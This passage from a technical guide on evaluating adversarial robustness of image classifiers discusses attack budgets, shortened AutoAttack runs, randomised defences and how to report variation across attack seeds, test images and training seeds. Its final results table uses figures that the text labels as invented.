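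Using too few target classes can also make a model look robust, because the attack may never target the class that is easiest to reach. AutoAttack's nine targets help even on datasets with far more than ten classes. On a CIFAR-100 model by Hendrycks and colleagues, APGD with the DLR loss left 31.66% accuracy with five untargeted runs and 28.48% with nine targets. On Engstrom's ImageNet model, the figures were 32.0% and 27.7%. This comparison doesn't vary the number of targets, so it can't show how much further a tenth or fiftieth target would lower accuracy.

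### AutoAttack's own budget

AutoAttack fixes these settings so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them, but changing them can still change the result. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square reduced accuracy to 20.44% with AutoAttack's limit of 5,000 queries and one run. Croce and Hein then allowed it 10,000 queries and ten restarts, up to 20 times as many queries per image, and accuracy fell to 8.0%. They ran the longer attack on only 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, far less than the 12-point difference. Because they changed the query limit and the number of restarts together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

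The computation budget can also affect which of two attacks looks stronger. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, their l_1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 8 of 13 models with 4,000 passes per image, and on all 13 with 12,000. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that attacks with built-in restarts or a search for good settings have an unfair advantage when computation is unlimited. A fair comparison should count the passes used for restarts and searches.

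### A shortened AutoAttack

Researchers with little computing power often run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* presents a module that can replace the last layer of an existing robust model and classify images by their distance from typical examples of each class. The paper tests this module without FAB, with 40 APGD steps instead of 100, and on a fixed set of 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the total. It justifies the shorter attack by arguing that vulnerable images usually fail early and robust ones rarely fail later, but acknowledges that some borderline images survive only because the attack is short.

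A 40-step run of APGD also differs from the first 40 steps of a 100-step run, because its first check on whether to halve the step size comes after 9 steps instead of 22.

Scores from the short attack are not comparable with leaderboard scores. For the top CIFAR-10 model, the paper's baseline under the short attack is 74.1%, while the full AutoAttack left 73.71%. With the new module, the model scored 76.4% under the short attack. That is a gain of 2.3 points over the paper's baseline, but it would appear to be 2.7 points if a reader compared the new score with the leaderboard.

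The paper argues that its comparisons remain fair because every model was attacked with the same settings. This holds only if the short attack misses about as many adversarial examples with the module as without it. The module's output can jump when the original classifier changes its prediction, which makes gradients less useful, so a longer attack may find more adversarial examples. To address this, the paper also attacks two substitute models, one of them a smooth version of the module, and runs Square on the real one. Even so, its smallest gain, from 42.7% to 43.1% on CIFAR-100, is only 10 of the 2,500 images, and the short attack inflates scores by more than that (0.5 points). The gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 are less likely to come from the shortcuts.

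A short attack is useful during development, when a researcher compares many versions of a model. For the final results, the researcher can run the standard attack on every test image that the short attack has not already broken.

### What the steps of an attack reveal

The loss during an attack may not show whether the settings are strong enough. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded PGD attacks step by step on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. The study trained one small network in three ways: normally, adversarially at an l_infinity limit of 0.1, and adversarially at a limit of 0.2. PGD took 20 steps of size epsilon/4. The robust accuracies below use the worst result for each image across three restarts.

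| Training | Clean | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule ran PGD once on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, recording step by step the loss and the similarity in direction between successive gradients, as well as the step at which the model first gave a wrong answer. The two adversarially trained models had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies differ by 60 points at a limit of 0.2. Durgule concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, and that the time to the first mistake distinguishes the models better.

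The comparison behind this conclusion mixes two limits. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. Durgule also reports the time to the first mistake at 0.1, so that measure has the same problem. Judging by the robust accuracies, about 85% and 89% of the images that the two models classify correctly are still classified correctly under attack at that limit, which leaves little room for a sharp difference between the models.

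At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2. Durgule infers that a robust model doesn't need stable gradients. But unstable gradients also make PGD less effective, so the second model's 68.24% may be too high, and Durgule didn't run a gradient-free attack to check. Durgule also didn't vary the step size, the number of steps or the number of restarts, but considered 20 steps sufficient because the loss had levelled off by then.

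### Why a plateau doesn't prove convergence

A plateau in robust accuracy shows only that more of the same search would add little. Atzmon's model had a robust accuracy of 78.94% under each of seven attacks, but this estimate was at least 38 points too high. Changing the step size could not help because the cross-entropy gradient had vanished.

*MemLoss* (2025) proposes a way to reuse old adversarial examples in training. It found that extra PGD steps or restarts barely lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model, and took this as a sign that the model was free of gradient obfuscation. That reads too much into the result, because a model that hides its gradients completely would pass the same test. The paper also ran AutoAttack, which gives better evidence because its attacks use different losses and one of them needs no gradients.

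A plateau can be misleading even when the gradients are useful, if some adversarial examples are hard to find. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 500 of the images that seem robust actually have adversarial examples. If each restart has a 0.1% chance of breaking each of these 500 images, ten restarts would break about 5 of them and twenty would break about 10. Doubling the restarts would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.05 points, which looks like convergence, but the accuracy would still be almost 5 points too high.

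Agreement between different kinds of attack is more convincing. For example, targeted APGD-DLR and FAB search in different ways, but the accuracies of Engstrom's CIFAR-10 model under the two attacks were within half a percentage point of each other. But only a certified lower bound close to the measured accuracy can rule out a large remaining error.

### Settings of spatial attacks

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing rotations and translations on defences presented as general, but the results are hard to interpret without the attack's settings. Some settings define which images the threat model permits, while others determine how thoroughly the attack searches those images.

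| Setting | What it affects | How it can make a model look robust |
|---|---|---|
| Range of angles and shifts | Threat model | A narrow range leaves out harmful transformations. |
| Padding | Threat model | The model may have trained on the same filling. |
| Interpolation | Threat model and search | If each new pixel copies its nearest neighbour, its value changes only in jumps, and a gradient-based search gets a slope of zero. |
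| Grid spacing | Search | Harmful transformations may lie between the grid points. |
| Number of random tries, k | Search | A few tries can easily miss harmful transformations that make up a small share of the range. |
| Whether the unchanged image counts | Scoring | An attack that scores only its final image can correct some of the model's mistakes. |

The settings that define the threat model should stay fixed when an evaluator compares models. The evaluator can check how much the results depend on the search settings by searching more thoroughly. For example, halving the spacing of a grid with 5 by 5 shifts and 31 angles gives 9 by 9 shifts and 61 angles, or 4,941 transformations instead of 775. The finer grid contains every point of the coarser one, so accuracy can only fall or stay the same. For random search, the evaluator can draw 1,000 transformations once and report the accuracy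 after the first 10, 100 and 1,000.

A description of a flow-field attack also needs to include the largest displacement and how the attack measures it, the width of any smoothing filter, the weight of any smoothness penalty, and the number of optimisation steps.

### How to report sensitivity

The most useful single result is a curve of accuracy against the attack's compute budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations and checking that doubling the iterations no longer increases it. An evaluator might use 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 iterations and report the total passes per image for each, so that readers can compare attacks that use different numbers of passes per step. The evaluator should add iterations until the curve levels off, then repeat the process with at least one other loss and one gradient-free attack.

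The report should include every setting tried, even those that gave weaker attacks, because comparing them shows how much the result depends on the choice. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) is a good example, as it reports how its results change with the perturbation limit epsilon, the number of restarts, the step sizes and the PGD budget. Its attack combines a one-step attack with restarts at two step sizes that scale with epsilon, epsilon/4 and epsilon/10.

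For the final score, the evaluator should treat each setting as a separate attack and take the worst result for each image, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. For a deterministic model, trying many settings can't make the score unfairly low, since each success is a real adversarial example. But it can make a comparison unfair if one model is tested with more settings than another. Tuning an attack on a baseline and reusing the same settings on a new defence may also make the defence look more robust than it is.

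To repeat an attack on small pixel changes, another researcher needs the following details.

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Test images | Number, and how the evaluator chose them |
| Threat model | Norm, epsilon and valid range of pixel values |
| Attack | Name, version, and any parts left out or added |
| Objective | Loss, targeted or untargeted, number of targets and how the attack picks them |
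| Search | Step size and how it changes, iterations, restarts and starting points |
| Black-box attacks | Query limit per run and number of runs |
| Random models | Number of gradients or outputs averaged at each step |
| Scoring | Whether any misclassified image along the way counts, or only the last |

Even a complete list of settings can miss a detail that matters, so Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release their code and the exact model they evaluated, with a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an image.

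## How should random variation and repeated runs be reported?

A robust accuracy of "60% ± 0.5" means little unless the evaluator says what they repeated. The score can change because the attack starts from another random point, the model's outputs are random, the test set contains different images, or someone retrains the network with a new seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Measuring each source of variation requires a different kind of repetition.

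| Source of variation | What to repeat | What stays the same | How to combine the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack's random start | The attack, with a new seed | Model and images | Worst result for each image |
| Model's own randomness | Classification of the attacked images | Model and attacked images | Average |
| Choice of test images | Nothing, since a formula gives the error | Model and attack | Confidence interval |
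| Training seed | Training, then the attack | Training method, images and attack settings | Mean and standard deviation |

### Restarts on a deterministic model

When the model is deterministic, restarts are part of the attack's search, so the evaluator should keep the worst result for each image instead of an average. One success proves that an adversarial example exists, even if other runs fail. If an attack succeeds on an image 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%.

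Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly and the attack has this 30% chance of succeeding on each one. The model's true robust accuracy is 0%, but five runs can give very different scores.

| How the evaluator combines five runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the five totals | about 70% |
| Lowest of the five totals | about 68% |
| Worst result for each image | about 17% |

The lowest total is hardly better than the average, because each run fools the model on a different 30% of the images. A phrase such as "worst of five runs" is therefore ambiguous. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of agents that navigate a grid, rightly reports restarts separately from training seeds, but it describes its result as the minimum success rate across five restarts, which could mean the lowest of five totals.

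The number of restarts also has to match between models. If one model in the example faced five restarts and an identical one faced a single run, they would score 17% and 70%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports such a mismatch. Its CIFAR-10 model had 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD without restarts. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 images and measured 52.9%. The paper compares that 52.9% with a baseline 7.1 points lower, which had faced a weaker attack. The mismatch works against the new method, so it doesn't undermine the claimed gain. If the baseline had faced the stronger attack instead, the gain could have come from the restarts alone.

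### How much a new attack seed changes the score

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack barely changes between seeds on ordinary robust models. Croce and colleagues ran the attack with four seeds on four RobustBench models, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found standard deviations between 0.000 and 0.018 percentage points, or fewer than two images in 10,000. Changing software library versions had a larger effect, shifting one model's clean accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points. Evaluators should therefore report library versions as well as the seed.

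A small standard deviation across runs doesn't show that the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have adversarial examples that each run has only a 2% chance of finding. A typical run succeeds on about two of these images, with a standard deviation of 1.4 images, or 0.014 percentage points. That is as stable as the results above, but the measured robust accuracy is almost a full percentage point too high. Combining the runs image by image would reveal some of the missed examples.

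Other attacks and models vary more. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) ran a black-box attack, limited to 60 or 120 queries, with three seeds on eleven classifiers. The standard deviation was up to 1.2 points for a single classifier but at most 0.3 for the average of all eleven, because the classifiers' variations partly cancel. Reporting only the average can therefore make each classifier's result look more certain than it is.

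Attack results may also vary more on models with masked gradients. In Melis and colleagues' tests, switching random starts and gradient averaging on or off changed the two APGD attacks' success rate by up to 1.1 points on the k-winners-take-all model, compared with at most 0.2 on the ordinary models. The seed stayed fixed, so this is only indirect evidence of how much results vary between runs.

### Averaging over a model's own randomness

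A randomised model gives a different gradient each time, even for the same image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages several of them, so that the attack raises the loss over the model's random choices in general and not just for one of them. With 20 gradients, the search direction is

$$g = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \nabla_x L(f(x; r_j), y),$$

where $r_j$ is one random draw by the model. Suppose the slope for one pixel value averages 1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3, following a normal distribution. A single gradient has the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging 20 reduces the standard deviation to 0.67, and the sign, which is all that an l_infinity attack uses, is right 93% of the time.

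The averaging makes each step take 20 times as much computation. A 100-step run needs 4,000 passes instead of 200, and much more computation if the defence itself is slow. *ADBM* used 200 attack steps with 20 gradients each against DiffPure, which cleans an image in 100 steps, so attacking one image took 400,000 queries to the denoising network.

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested six randomised CIFAR-10 models. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step for En5RN, an ensemble of residual networks, and for two versions of a defence called ME-Net. On En5RN they also ran a modified Square Attack, which accepted a proposed change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. The other three models use JEM, a defence that adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to look more like the training data. They attacked one of these, JEM-0, without averaging because its random component has little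 influence. The table gives means at 8/255, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets.

| Model | Test images | Clean | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En5RN | 10,000 | 82.39% (0.14) | 45.56% (0.20) | 51.48% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 1,000 | 84.9% (0.6) | 26.3% (0.85) | 52.8% |
| ME-Net | 1,000 | 87.2% (0.3) | 18.2% (0.82) | 40.8% |
| JEM-10 | 10,000 | 90.99% (0.03) | 9.92% (0.03) | 47.6% |
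| JEM-1 | 10,000 | 92.31% (0.04) | 8.15% (0.05) | 41.8% |
| JEM-0 | 10,000 | 92.82% (0.05) | 6.36% (0.06) | 19.8% |

At 4/255, the three JEM models had between 42.55% and 47.97% accuracy, 8 to 25 points below the published figures. In all nine tests, the correction was far larger than the standard deviation.

The standard deviations, however, reflect only the models' noise. Croce and Hein made the adversarial examples once and classified them five times, so they didn't measure how much the score would change if the attack ran again. For JEM-1 and JEM-10, they reused the examples they had made on JEM-0 instead of running a separate attack. The true robust accuracy of those two models could be lower by much more than 0.05 points.

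The AutoAttack column uses, for each image, the example that fooled the model most often in the five runs. An evaluator who selects examples this way should score them on new runs. If two examples each fool the model half the time, the one that does better over five runs will appear to succeed about 62% of the time on average, because the evaluator picked the luckier one.

### Whether the attacker may try again

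A randomised model can have one accuracy against an attacker with a single try and a much lower one against an attacker who can resubmit the same image. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model classifies attacked image $i$ correctly in one try. If the tries are independent, the accuracies against one try and against $N$ tries are

$$A_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^N.$$

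With $p_i$ = 0.95, the model withstands ten tries 60% of the time and a hundred tries 0.6% of the time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They compared randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, with a version that uses the same noise every time. The random version was less robust to repeated tries at every number of copies they tested, including the usual 100. The fixed version's accuracy stayed constant because repeating an input always gives the same answer.

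A small standard deviation between runs can hide this weakness. En5RN's 0.20 points over 10,000 images would result if 1,600 of the attacked images each had an independent 50% chance of fooling the model in each run and the model's answers on the rest never changed. An attacker with five tries would fool the model on 97% of those 1,600 images instead of half, lowering accuracy by 7.5 points. The true pattern may be different, but the standard deviation alone can't rule this one out.

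The relevant accuracy depends on how the system is used. Lucas and colleagues consider systems that attackers can query easily and with little risk, such as an upload filter that lets people try again. A system that blocks a user after one suspicious attempt is closer to the single-try case. The evaluator should state $N$ and can also report $A_1$.

Each restart gives an attack on a randomised model another chance to succeed by luck. If the model classifies an unchanged image correctly 95% of the time, an attack that makes no useful change and checks its result once in each of ten restarts will appear to succeed 40% of the time. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by using a fixed set of noise vectors when it tests its classifier with restarts. Another solution is to let the attack choose its best example and then classify that example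 using new random draws.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) separates the attack from the scoring in this way for defences that clean images. It found that scoring with a single cleaning could be highly unstable, even when the attack had averaged 20 gradients. When it rescored existing adversarial examples from another attack, accuracy was substantially higher than originally reported. For one defence, rescoring took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation, so there is little reason to rely on a single cleaning.

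Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the model's randomness and confirming that the attack then works. If it still fails, something other than the randomness is probably stopping it. When Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack's version of PGD, accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the defence alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning rather than the randomness. But an attacker can easily average over two known patterns, so the 16-point rise from one pattern to two is probably due to a weakness in the attack.

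### Test images and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model keeps a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 60% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error from sampling test images is ±3.0 points with 1,000 images and ±1.0 point with 10,000. Running the same attack on the same 1,000 images with more seeds doesn't reduce this margin. For ME-Net with adversarial training, the margin with 1,000 images is ±2.7 points, more than three times the standard deviation between runs.

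Sampling error also matters in the earlier example, where 1,000 restarts left the model with 52.9% accuracy on 1,000 test images. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack left the same model with 54.92% accuracy on all 10,000. Accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 images would often differ from accuracy on the full set by two points, so these figures don't show that the restarts found anything AutoAttack missed.

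The interval covers only the variation from the choice of images and doesn't measure how good the attack was. The k-winners-take-all model's AutoAttack score has a margin of error of only 0.8 points, yet extra restarts of Square lowered the score by 11 points.

When two models face the same images, the evaluator should compare them image by image. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't favour either one. Let $b$ be the number that only model A gets right under attack and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy and its 95% interval are

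$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose model A scores 62% and model B scores 60% on the same 1,000 images. The margin of error on the 2-point difference depends on how often the models disagree. If only A is right on 40 images and only B is right on 20, the margin is 1.5 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5. If those counts are 150 and 130, the margin is 3.3 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of 4.3 points in both cases. Evaluators should publish the result for each image, because readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone.

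### Training seeds

The training seed matters when someone claims that a training method is better, because a single network may have done well by chance. It matters less to a user who wants to know how robust one finished network is.

For $m$ trained networks, let $\bar{z}$ be the mean score and $s$ the sample standard deviation. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which tests text classifiers trained with three or four seeds, uses the 95% interval

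$$\bar{z} \pm t_{0.975,\,m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The factor $t$ accounts for $s$ being only a rough estimate when it comes from a few networks. The margin is about 2.5 times $s$ with three networks and 1.2 times $s$ with five, so going from three seeds to five roughly halves the interval.

Three studies from 2025 indicate the usual spread for adversarially trained classifiers. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* tested four fast training methods under AutoAttack. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* lists five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with far fewer images in some classes than in others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* used a variant of AutoAttack that changes only a few pixels. The table shows their results in that order.

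| Test | Networks | Mean robust accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 2/255 | 3 per method | 71.5% to 76.1% | 0.37 to 0.68 |
| Unbalanced CIFAR-100, PGD | 5 | 22.3% | 0.15 |
| Sparse changes, 20 pixels | 3 per method | 61.2% to 65.5% | 0.2 to 0.7 |

These spreads between training runs are many times larger than the variation between AutoAttack seeds, so a second training run is usually more informative than a second attack run. With three networks and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so a one-point improvement could be due to chance.

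It also matters whether a reported spread is labeled as a variance or a standard deviation. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* calls the same figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. If 0.2 were a variance, the standard deviation would be about 0.45.

A weak attack can overstate robustness even when scores are stable across training seeds. At 8/255, one method in the first row had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a much larger gap than any in the last column. A mean can also hide a failed run. Some fast methods suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls to nearly zero while clean accuracy stays high. If three networks score 45%, 45% and 0%, their mean is 30%, although none of them scored near that. Listing every score, as the long-tailed study does, avoids this problem.

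Worst-case scores can vary more between training runs than averages do. In the path-finding study, three training seeds gave average success rates under attack of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but success rates in the hardest test condition were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a much larger spread for proofs of robustness. Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds and tried to verify each on 100 images. At an l_infinity limit of 0.007, they could verify a mean of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation in the share of images verified was 11.8 points. None of the 11 earlier papers they surveyed gave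 confidence intervals, and the largest improvement any of them claimed was 9.85 points.

Le and Cao's call for confidence intervals is reasonable, but their 28.9-point spread shouldn't be applied to those 11 papers or to attack results. They used ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, and stopped each run once it reached a set accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. They also chose limits where verified accuracy changes quickly. Its mean fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in robustness produces a large difference in score. An image also counted as unverified if the proof took more than five minutes, so some of the spread may reflect how easy the networks are to verify.

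Le and Cao also compared each network's results on two halves of the 100 images, to test whether a seed that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. Anyone who releases the best of several networks should therefore choose it using separate validation images and report the test scores of all the networks.

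### An example of a results table

The table below uses invented figures to show one way to report these kinds of variation separately. The figures describe a deterministic CIFAR-10 network, trained with three seeds and tested on all 10,000 test images. The evaluator chose the released network using validation images. AutoAttack is the standard version with an l_infinity limit of 8/255. The rotation grid tries 31 angles from −30 to 30 degrees, 2 degrees apart, with bilinear interpolation and black corners. The last row counts an image as correct only if the network withstands both attacks, each applied separately to the original image.

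| Test | Released network, with 95% margin for the choice of images | Attack repeated with five seeds | Three training seeds | Mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.00% ± 0.64 | no random choices | 88.00%, 87.70%, 88.15% | 87.95% (0.23) |
| AutoAttack, one run | 60.00% ± 0.96 | standard deviation 0.02; worst result for each image 59.92% | 60.00%, 59.40%, 60.30% | 59.90% (0.46) |
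| Rotation grid | 22.00% ± 0.81 | no random choices | 22.00%, 24.10%, 20.60% | 22.23% (1.76) |
| Worst of AutoAttack and grid | 18.50% ± 0.76 | not repeated | 18.50%, 20.10%, 17.20% | 18.60% (1.45) |
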